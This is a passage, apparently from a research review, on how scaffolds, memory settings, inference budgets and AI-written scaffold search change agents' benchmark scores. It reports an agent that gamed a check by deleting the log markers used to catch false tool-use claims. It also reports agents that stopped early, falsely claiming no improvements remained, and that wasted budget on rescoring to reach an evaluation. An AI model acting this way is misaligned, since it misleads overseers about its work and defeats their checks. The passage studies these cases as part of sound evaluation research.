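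The gain from making more independent attempts can be calculated exactly and used as a baseline. If one group contains n independent attempts and another contains m, each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the group of n wins with probability n/(n + m). Ten times as many attempts gives odds of 10 to 1, or 400 Elo points. At small budgets, several of the agents improved faster than this, so they were making good use of their earlier work. By the largest budgets, all four improved more slowly than this on all tasks combined, so continuing an attempt helped less than starting a new one would have.

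On one packing problem, Liu and colleagues decided how to divide 100 million tokens based on when the agent's gains fell below this standard. Three sessions scored 264 Elo points above one long session and 355 above ten short ones, equivalent to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. That is a large gain from the same weights and number of tokens, though the best number of sessions will differ between tasks.

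People seem to make better use of long periods than AI agents do. In programming contests lasting several days, the agents levelled off within a day, while the strongest human contestants kept improving and overtook them. METR (2026) likewise says that agents' gains diminish faster than people's on most current tasks, but that this could change.

### Agents that leave their budget unused

An agent can also stop while more work would still help. Fulcrum Research's *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (2026) tests this by having an agent work out what a hidden judge likes in poems. The agent writes instructions for a poem-writing model, and each poem the judge scores uses up one "label" from a fixed allowance. When it finishes, the agent submits its best instructions for a test on new topics. A score of 0 matches poems written without guidance, and a score of 1 matches those of a model that can see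 the judge's criteria.

Agents did better when they were allowed more labels, but by default they didn't use all of them. As the allowance grew, they used more labels but a smaller share of the allowance.

In follow-up experiments, the researchers tried to make Opus 4.6 continue for longer. Telling it to work harder each time it submitted helped little. In 13 of 15 runs with 10,000 labels, the agent eventually claimed that it had run out of improvements, with more than half its labels left on average. Another version withheld the final evaluation until the agent had used 95% of its labels. Agents responded by rescoring old instructions in large batches, which used up the labels without teaching them much.

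A different message worked better. It told the agent that near-perfect scores of around 9 were possible and that a score of 4 was far below the best. With 1,000 labels available, this raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412. For Opus 4.6, the researchers added advice to test varied ideas and check promising ones carefully. With 10,000 labels available, the agent then scored higher while using fewer labels and about 1.3 times as many tokens.

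Combining that prompt with fresh starts produced the largest gains, roughly doubling the score at every allowance. Whenever the agent submitted, the scaffold replaced it with a new copy that received a summary and all the earlier results. With 1,000 labels, agents already used most of their allowance, but fresh starts still helped, and the agents used about 2.4 times as many tokens. Some of the improvement therefore comes from a larger inference budget that the agent would not have used without the fresh starts.

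The prompt also supplied a fact that users rarely have. Nobody trying to break a speed record knows how much faster the program can become, and falsely promising that a large improvement is possible could make an agent waste its budget or exploit a loophole. The experiments are good evidence that an agent can stop working before it has done the best it can. They are weaker evidence that scores would double on other work, since all the tasks involved poetry and only five judges.

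### What cheaper tokens make possible

The cost of running a model can fall even if its weights stay fixed. Faster chips, cheaper electricity and better serving software all lower the cost of each token. The software can process many users' requests together, or save its computations on text that an agent will soon resend. Operators can also save money by storing each weight less precisely, but that changes the weights slightly and may reduce accuracy.

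Falling market prices are a poor measure of these savings. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the price of a given level of performance falls tenfold each year, but part of that fall comes from newer models that reach the same level with less computation, which would not help a capped model. Measuring the rest would require running one set of published weights on successive generations of chips and serving software, with the same prompts and response speed.

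The effect of a given fall in the price of tokens is easier to estimate. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, each further point takes about twice as many tokens after a doubling as before it, so halving the price makes one more doubling worthwhile. With the exponent of 0.6 from AISI's cyber tasks, halving the price would multiply the affordable time horizon by about 1.5, and a tenfold fall would multiply it by about 4.

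According to MIRI, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 25 times as much inference compute to reach the same performance. At that rate, increasing the inference budget tenfold improves performance about as much as increasing training compute fivefold. This holds only until performance plateaus, as it did for models from every period MIRI examined.

For a single difficult task, price may already matter less than whether the agent can use the tokens. AISI's cyber runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. Several hours of an expert's time would normally cost far more. Cheaper tokens would matter most to someone running thousands of agents or needing many attempts to get one success.

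## Scores of unchanged models in the months after release

Once a model is released, thousands of people experiment with it, and some publish their results. The best published score therefore tends to rise for a while even if the model's weights stay the same. These scores are the closest measure of what people have got out of a fixed model. But they need careful checking, because the weights may have changed while the model's name stayed the same, the first and last scores may come from different tasks, and people rarely publish failed attempts.

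### Three records from 2023 and 2024

In March 2023, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research, reported that an early version of GPT-4 solved 42.5% of the MATH benchmark. In August, *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification*, by Zhou and colleagues, reported 84.3% with a version of GPT-4 that could run Python. That version scored 69.7% with an ordinary prompt, and 73.5% when the prompt also told it to check its answer with code and try again if the check failed. The remaining gain came from sampling several solutions and choosing the final answer by a vote that gave more weight to solutions that had passed their own check.

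The score doubled in five months, but the weights had probably changed. The March figure came from a version that OpenAI was still developing, and OpenAI had probably trained the Code Interpreter version further to use its tool. Some of the 27-point rise from 42.5% to 69.7% may therefore come from new weights. The 14.6 points that Zhou and colleagues added to Code Interpreter are better evidence of how much prompting and voting can raise a score.

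*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, published in November 2023 by Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, introduced Medprompt, a way of prompting GPT-4 on multiple-choice medical exams. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 81.7% with a plain prompt. Medprompt raised the score to 90.2%, removing almost half the errors. Adding a few solved examples gained 2.2 points, then having the model write out its reasoning gained 3.4, and choosing examples similar to the question gained 0.8. Shuffling the answer options and taking the most common answer over several runs gained the last 2.1. Medprompt did about as well on held-out questions.

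GPT-4o improved much more on ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle in this benchmark gives a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver applies the rule to a new grid. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, put GPT-4o at 5% (quoted in Willison, 2024). In June 2024, about five weeks after GPT-4o's release, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported 50% on public puzzles. His scaffold had GPT-4o write around 8,000 Python programs per puzzle and kept those that reproduced the example pairs, which served as a built-in check. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, later measured 43% for his method on unpublished puzzles.

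The fair comparison is therefore between 5% and 43%. Human work also contributed to Greenblatt's gain, since he wrote long prompts with worked examples and changed how the grids appeared as text. The record had fallen by December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, although OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public training puzzles.

### Outside scaffolds on SWE-bench

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks scores on SWE-bench over time rather than the scores of one model. It plots one line for the strongest model available at the time in a simple ReAct agent, and another for the strongest agent anyone had built. The gap between the lines was largest in late 2024, when scaffolding gave "an almost 40% increase in average success rate".

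AISI doesn't say whether its figure of almost 40% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points, but a relative increase fits the other evidence better. The best systems solved about 62% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2024. A lead of almost 40 points would put the simple agent at little more than 22%, but Anthropic had already reported 49% with its own simple scaffold in October. If AISI used the same version of the benchmark, a relative increase of 40% would mean a lead of roughly 17 points.

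Even 17 points probably overstates what a typical scaffold added. The upper line shows the best of many public entries, while the lower one shows a single agent that AISI didn't try to optimise. Both lines also switch to a new model whenever a stronger one appears. The comparison does show that, for some time, a new model in a simple scaffold scored below the best agent built on the previous generation.

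The lines later moved closer together. AISI suggests that scaffolds may have become less useful, that scores may be nearing the benchmark's maximum, or that outside developers may need time to adapt their scaffolds to new models. The controlled coding comparisons from 2026 support the first explanation, at least for software, because most showed small differences even on harder tasks where scores had room to rise.

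### How ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent

The most detailed record of this kind is for ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that ARC Prize released in March 2026. According to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game is played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, and the agent can press a few keys, undo a move or click a cell. The agent has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting, and later levels require it to combine what it learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize published 25 of the games and keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for its competition.

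An agent scores higher when it finishes levels in fewer actions. If a good human tester needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a actions, the agent scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. Because the ratio is squared, a moderate difference in efficiency can produce a large difference in score. An agent that finishes every level with 26% more actions than the human scores about 63%, and one that takes ten times as many actions scores 1%.

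When the benchmark came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports that the best official score was still only 1.5% on 30 June.

### Two settings that tripled a score

GPT-5.6 Sol raised the official ARC-AGI-3 record to 7.8% in July and scored 13.3% on the public games. OpenAI found these low scores puzzling because the same model had finished Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to ARC Prize's scaffold.

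The scaffold deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and short notes but not the plans behind them. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A single frame of the game has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 frames. People need about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of one public game, so the scaffold could delete the start of that level before Sol finished it.

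To study the failures of earlier models, ARC Prize wrote a winning strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare the models' recorded reasoning with it for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Opus 4.8 cleared three levels, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, cycling through five theories that contradicted one another. A model that can no longer see its earlier theories, or the evidence against them, could easily behave this way, so the cycling is not necessarily a sign of poor reasoning.

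OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and it replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The change was reasonable, although OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so ARC Prize had been testing Sol under conditions that rarely occur in actual use. Chollet largely accepted this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he says that scaffolds made for the benchmark are off limits, but general settings available to every customer are acceptable if testers report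 them along with the cost.

### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Claude Opus 5 took the official record on 24 July with 30.16%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that there was time to test it only at high reasoning effort, not at the maximum. Four weeks later, NVIDIA (2026) reported that Opus 5 had scored 100% when run in AVO, a coding agent that NVIDIA first built to speed up programs that run on its chips. AVO keeps a lasting memory, and a supervisor steps in when the main agent stops making progress. For the games, NVIDIA changed the task-specific tools and the evaluation but kept the underlying agent.

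Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a simpler set-up. Software saved every board to a log file, and Opus 5 could search the log and run its own scripts before choosing its next moves. The model wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. The Strands team says this is the same minimal scaffold its customers use, but the published code also includes tools from PRO-LONG, a research project that had worked on ARC-AGI-3. A third set-up, by the researcher Jeremy Berman, reached about 96% with Opus 5.

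Other models did nearly as well. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Schema, a scaffold in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and plans with it. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reported that a GPT-5.6 model got a perfect score in a project in which agents learn from one another.

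| Model | Scaffold | Score on the 25 public games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with reasoning kept and compaction | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.6 (version not specified) | ARC-AGI-Arcade | 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | Standard | 4.9% |
| Opus 4.8, with Fable 5 on its weak games | Schema | 99.0% |
| Opus 5 | Berman's | about 96% |
| Opus 5 | Strands | 99.95% |
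| Opus 5 | AVO | 100% |

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are the most informative because they cover one named model on one set of games. Adding memory alone raised its score from 13% to 38%. Most of the remaining gain came when the model could also write and test programs, although Schema's reruns of weak games also contributed.

For Opus 5, both NVIDIA and Strands Agents give 30% as the starting point, but that score comes from the semi-private games. The difference in tasks probably explains only a little of the 70-point rise, because in the standard scaffold Sol scored just 5.5 points higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones, and Opus 4.8 just 3.4 points higher.

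A more serious problem is that anyone building a scaffold can study the public games. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves, so a perfect score doesn't require any intelligence. None of these developers reports doing anything like that, but a developer who watches an agent fail on a game, improves the scaffold and tries again will fit the scaffold to that game without meaning to.

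An early experiment tested how well such scaffolds transfer. ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, a scaffold from a team at Duke raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with and without it. Neither game was one of the original three, so the gains carried over to some new games but not others. *ARC-AGI-3* goes too far in taking this as evidence that gains on familiar games do not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

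### GPT-6 Astra under two scaffolds

ARC Prize produced a much better comparison, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, when OpenAI released the model in September. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two scaffolds, at six levels of reasoning effort. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write in its visible replies. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

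| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

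The headline comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses the best result from each scaffold, and those results come from different effort levels. With both scaffolds at maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points.

This is the cleanest evidence in these records. One organisation ran both tests on the same unpublished games and reported results at every effort level. OpenAI had never seen the games, so it could not have adjusted the adapter to them, and any customer can use the adapter's features. The model did not get a code interpreter or other new tools. The gain didn't come from a bigger budget, because the adapter cost less at every effort level.

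The gap is too large to be due to chance. ARC Prize ran each combination only once, so individual figures are uncertain, and low effort oddly did worse than none in the standard scaffold. But even if an agent could only win or lose each game, a score of about 63% on 55 games would have a margin of error of roughly 13 points. The adapter's lead was far larger than that in all six comparisons.

The scoring formula doesn't explain much of the gap between the two scaffolds either. ARC Prize mentions 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both. The 80 public and semi-private games and six effort levels make 480 combinations, and Astra must have solved nearly all of them with the adapter. It therefore probably solved only about a third in the standard scaffold, so most of the missing points come from games it never completed rather than from wasted moves.

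ARC Prize didn't test the adapter's features separately, so it is less clear which matters most. With reasoning effort set to none, the model should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter added 61.5 points. Better handling of the long history may therefore account for much of the gain, at least at that setting.

Astra also needed less help than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol reached 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings and came close to 100% only in scaffolds that let it write programs, while Astra passed 96% with memory alone. Astra's notes contain a compact, code-like shorthand for the objects and rules in each game, so it seems to have done on its own some of what Schema did for Sol. *ARC-AGI-3* had predicted something like this, citing the example of chain of thought, which outsiders first added through prompts and OpenAI later trained into o1.

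ARC Prize has since tested other models both ways. Most of the scores below come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. The adapter figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the scaffold, but the other models' scores there match their adapter results.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
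| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |

The effect therefore extends beyond OpenAI. In the standard scaffold, these four models' scores span 31 points and Fable 5.2 leads, but with their own developers' memory features, they are within 3 points of each other and Fable 5.2 is nearly last. The benchmark can no longer separate the models under those conditions, or measure any further gain for GPT-6.2 Astra.

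### The case for the standard scaffold

ARC Prize still uses the standard scaffold, even though it hides much of what a model can do, partly so that models can be compared. Every company manages context differently, and a shared minimal scaffold at least gives all models the same setup. ARC Prize also wants to know how a model copes with something new when nobody has prepared it. If a scaffold is full of human strategies, the score partly reflects the skill of the people who wrote the scaffold, and ARC Prize believes that a truly general AI should solve these games without that help.

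According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, human testers and models received the same instructions and the same list of actions, so neither had more information than the other.

The argument works well against Schema and other scaffolds built with these games in mind, but less well against the Provider Adapter, which contains no strategy for the games. The human comparison arguably supports using the adapter too. A person who works out on move 10 that red blocks are dangerous still knows it on move 11 without writing it down. In the standard scaffold, the model had the same information as the human testers but a much worse memory.

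Deciding what to write down is a skill that a capable agent should have, and the standard score is a fair test of it. But that score is a poor measure of whether a model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, because a model can fail just by keeping bad notes. The adapter's score is the relevant one for elicitation. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

The 36-point gap at maximum effort also reflects a weakness in the standard scaffold, which discards the model's reasoning. Popular coding scaffolds already keep a long history in some form, which may be why switching between them raised scores so little. Astra's result is best read as evidence that a plausible test can badly underestimate a model.

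### Selection, leaks and moving baselines

A record keeps only the best result, which is partly luck. Selecting the better of two runs can raise scores even when the selection rule is openly stated, as it was in Schema. Zeng and colleagues ran every game once, reran those that scored below 80 with a stronger model or more reasoning effort, and kept the higher score for each game. Suppose an agent wins any given game 80% of the time and scores nothing otherwise. Rerunning the losses once and keeping the better result raises its average to 96%, even though the agent hasn't improved. Schema's first-run scores would show how much this mattered. Its 99% also combines results from two models, so it can't serve as a record for either.

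Selection matters much less for Astra, because its best adapter score is only 1.6 points above the 98.3% average of all six. The choice of comparison had a far bigger effect. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's best adapter score, 99.9%, with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold. Readers of ARC Prize's list of results could easily make the same mistake, because it puts Sol's old score beside newer models' adapter scores without labels.

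Contamination, in which a model has trained on the test tasks or close copies of them, is harder to rule out. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from an earlier ARC benchmark, whose files represent colours as numbers. Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the numbers to colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the mapping or named the benchmark. Because of contamination, ARC Prize reports record scores only on tasks it hasn't published, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains.

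A company can train on games similar to a benchmark's secret ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by another developer, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Its lead on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore have been partly specific to the format, though there is no direct evidence that Anthropic intended this.

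Contamination can make a fixed model's scores too high, but it should affect the starting score as well as the final one, so it can't easily explain why Astra gained 36 points on the same games from a change of scaffold. It is a bigger problem when the two scores come from different tasks, as they do for Opus 5.

It is also uncertain which of the two sets is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones, and the standard-scaffold scores of Sol and Opus 4.8 are consistent with this. ARC Prize's later *Official Testing Policy* states that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, and doesn't explain the change. ARC Prize may have learned more about the games as stronger models played them. But the policy also warns that a narrowing gap between the two sets can be a sign that the semi-private games are leaking, so the reversal deserves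 an explanation.

Results on the fully private games would settle some of this. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with a score of 72.56%, using software that runs offline. People can evidently build systems that play previously unseen games. But entrants could train their models, so the result doesn't show how much of the score came from a good scaffold rather than new weights.

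A model's first published score can also change. OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra announcement after publishing it, according to a *Fortune* finding reported by TNW. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, a security benchmark, rose from 5.5% to 11.5% because the new figure used a level of reasoning effort that OpenAI doesn't sell. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. OpenAI attributes a few points of variation in most evaluations to the model version, the scaffold and the particular run. Anyone who later measured Sol's progress from the first figure would have counted OpenAI's revision as a doubling of the score.

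## Scaffolds written and improved by AI models

People designed or directed most of the scaffolds behind the scores above, but a model can do this work too. One model, the proposer, edits the prompts or code around a second model, which may be a copy of itself. Software runs the edited agent on a set of tasks and stores its score, often with a full log of what it did. The proposer reads these results before making its next change. After many rounds, the search returns the best version of the scaffold, and the models' weights stay the same throughout. Because the proposer sees results from the tasks used in the search, it can write answers to them into the scaffold, so results on held-out tasks matter most.

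### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for a real AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a benchmark test. Their first agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could show or overwrite only whole files. On SWE-bench Verified, each round worked as follows:

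1. The software picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. OpenAI's o1 read the log of a task that the parent had failed and proposed one general improvement.
3. The parent made that change to its own code, which produced a child.
4. The child attempted 10 tasks. If it could still edit code, it entered the archive and attempted 50 more, and the strongest children attempted another 140.

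The chance of picking an agent as a parent was proportional to this weight, where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of working children it already had:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the software is almost three times as likely to pick it. The rule gives weaker agents a chance because some of them lead to better ones. For example, two ancestors of the best agent scored below their parents. The final score was 39.7% when the software always picked the top scorer and 23.0% when it kept only the latest agent.

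With the full method, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% in 80 rounds, which took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. The gain was large in good part because the starting agent was weak. Anthropic had already reported 49% for the same model in a simple scaffold of its own, though the two scores cover different numbers of tasks. The search seems to have ended up roughly where a competent engineer would have started, but more impressively, it got there without an engineer.

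The changes it found were sensible. The agent learned to view a file by line and replace a specific passage, and later versions made several attempts and had a model choose the best. Making several attempts uses more inference, and the better agents did cost more to run.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, with o3-mini solving the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still writing the changes. On the 50 tasks used in the search, the score rose by 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, it rose by 16.5 points, from 14.2% to 30.7%, so the gain was about a third smaller.

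They then tested the best agents with other models and on the other benchmark.

| Agent developed on | Tested on | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Verified, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Verified, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
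| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements are general. The evidence is convincing for the agent developed on SWE-bench Verified but not for the one developed on Polyglot, which gained little more than a point with a new model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower than its predecessor in the starting scaffold, so the scaffold was probably a serious handicap on large codebases, and removing that handicap would help almost any model. The Polyglot search may instead have corrected weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

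The design also made cheating possible, because o1's prompt for diagnosing failures included the benchmark's private tests, and o1 could have passed answers on to the agent. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this in the logs and code, and the gain on Polyglot supports their conclusion. However, an agent clearly cheated in a side experiment meant to stop agents from claiming to have used tools that they never ran. It raised its score by deleting the log markers that the scoring code used to detect such claims.

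### Searching over prompts and over whole scaffolds

A search can also change only the prompts and leave the code alone. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) ran a prompt on a few training questions, then had a model rewrite it using the log, the score and any written feedback, such as an error message. If the new version did better on those questions, the software tested it on a larger validation set. To choose the next prompt to rewrite, the software drew from all the prompts that held the top score on at least one validation question, favouring those that did so on many. On four benchmarks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the prompt with the best average.

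On the test sets of six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 45.2% to 54.9%, and that of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0% to 65.2%. For Qwen3 8B, it needed an average of about 3,900 task attempts per benchmark. Prompts developed for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the gain from searching on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The prompts must therefore have been mostly about the tasks rather than the quirks of one model.

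The largest gain was on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 38% to 69% with a prompt that instructed it to search for whatever the first search had missed instead of rephrasing the question. Its score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, rose only 5 points.

Agrawal and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, looking for a prompt that would lower the score without removing any information the model needed. Adding harmless-looking trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's score on a mathematics competition from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

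*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code as a "proposer" that rewrote the scaffold's code. A typical run tested about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds. The proposer could search a folder containing every scaffold's code, scores and logs, and in the most demanding setting it read a median of 82 files per round. On a text classification task, the median scaffold scored 50.0% when the proposer could read the logs, compared with about 35% when it saw only scores or scores with summaries.

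The selected classification scaffold scored 48.6% on held-out test questions, 7.7 points above the best human-designed scaffold. On nine datasets not used in the search, it scored 2.9 points higher than the same human-designed scaffold.

For olympiad mathematics, the search produced code that retrieves similar problems from a collection of at least 500,000 solved problems. One scaffold raised the average score of five models by 4.7 points, and four of those models were not used in the search. This is good evidence that the scaffold transfers between models, but ordinary keyword retrieval raised the average by 3.4 points, so the search added only about 1.3 points.

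The best-known result comes from Lee and colleagues, whose search produced a scaffold with which Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. One of the scaffolds the search started from already scored 74.7%, a difference of about one and a half tasks. They used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final test. They checked the code for text copied from particular tasks, but that can't rule out subtler fitting or a lucky final score.

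### Whose knowledge the scaffold contains

A scaffold written by a stronger model may carry some of that model's own ability. *AI4AI at Test-Time* compared scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini built for itself with scaffolds that other, mostly stronger models built for it. GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.49 on the study's belief-tracking questions without a scaffold, and each builder saw 195 labelled examples of these questions before writing one. In OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.17 with its own scaffold and an average of 0.31 with the other models' scaffolds. In Cursor, a coding tool that isn't tied to one developer's models, the corresponding gains were 0.22 and 0.27.

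The 0.31 figure averages only two builders. Calculated from the study's other averages, the gain was about 0.41 with GPT-5.5's scaffolds and about 0.22 with Codex-5.3's, so most of the advantage came from GPT-5.5. Scaffolds also worked better when the builder reasoned more. Across two platforms, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.71 with scaffolds that Opus 4.7 built at low reasoning effort and 0.86 with those it built at the highest.

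Much of the builder's knowledge seems to have ended up in the scaffold. The more questions a scaffold answered with ordinary code, without calling GPT-5.4-mini, the higher it tended to score (a correlation of 0.72). On BigToM, a benchmark generated from templates, code answered about 94% of the questions. One scaffold by Opus 4.7 scored 0.88 by answering every question on all four benchmarks with code, so GPT-5.4-mini contributed nothing to that score, which measures only the program Opus wrote.

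Some of the knowledge also came from the 195 labelled examples, since GPT-5.4-mini improved when it used them to build its own scaffold. But stronger builders got more out of the same examples, so if all models are capped at the same level, the gains from self-built scaffolds are the better guide to how much a model can improve.

In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe an even starker example of code replacing the model. They used Meta-Harness, with Opus 4.8 as the proposer, to help a model with 0.8 billion weights do simulated household chores. The scaffold grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and completed every task in the search set without ever calling the model. It contained a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found and fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning them.

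To find out how common this is, Ding and colleagues divided each gain into three parts. First, they gave the original scaffold as much inference as the new one used, and attributed any rise in its score to the extra inference. Next, they disabled the parts of the new scaffold that exploited patterns in the benchmark, and counted the drop in score as overfitting. The rest of the gain is an upper limit on general improvement, because they could have missed some of the parts that exploited the benchmark.

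Of 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, 21 showed a significant gain on the tasks used in the search. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of that gain and extra inference for 14%. In five of the 21, the new scaffold did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

How much of the gain was overfitting depended heavily on the benchmark. On the household chores and a set of mathematics questions, most of it was. Several searches found, for example, that the same answer choice was repeatedly correct in the mathematics questions. On SWE-bench Verified, a much larger share of the gain could be general. For one Qwen model, that share was 94% of a 33-point gain. However, two other models whose gains contained no detected shortcut still did worse on held-out bugs.

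Whether a shortcut counts as overfitting depends partly on what the program is for. A program that does household chores without using a model is useful in a house that matches the simulation, but its success is almost no evidence of what the model could do elsewhere. Held-out tasks from the same benchmark may not reveal the problem, because they often share the pattern that the shortcut relies on.

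### Gains on games kept out of the search

Writing answers into a scaffold is harder on ARC-AGI-3 because each game has its own rules. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), seven models built scaffolds for themselves, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort. Each of these nine combinations made three independent attempts. In each attempt, the model wrote a scaffold from a minimal starting point, received its scores and logs on five development games, and revised the code twice. The researchers then tested all three versions on those five games and 20 held-out games, for a total of 2,025 evaluations (27 attempts × 3 versions × 25 games).

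Before any revision, the average scores were similar, at 26.1 on the development games and 24.5 on the held-out games. After two revisions, the development score had risen by 8.42 points and the held-out score by 2.80 (95% interval −1.44 to 7.35), so the revisions may have had a useful benefit on the held-out games or none. There is stronger evidence that development scores overstate progress, because the interval for the difference between the two gains, 1.78 to 9.77 points, excludes zero.

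The gain was probably smaller because the instructions asked models to use inference economically as well as to score highly, and some revisions saved money but lowered the score. The average cost per game fell from $10.30 to $7.57. In one attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped linking its responses together and switched to separate calls with a limited memory. Its cost fell by three quarters, and its held-out score fell from 44 to 22.

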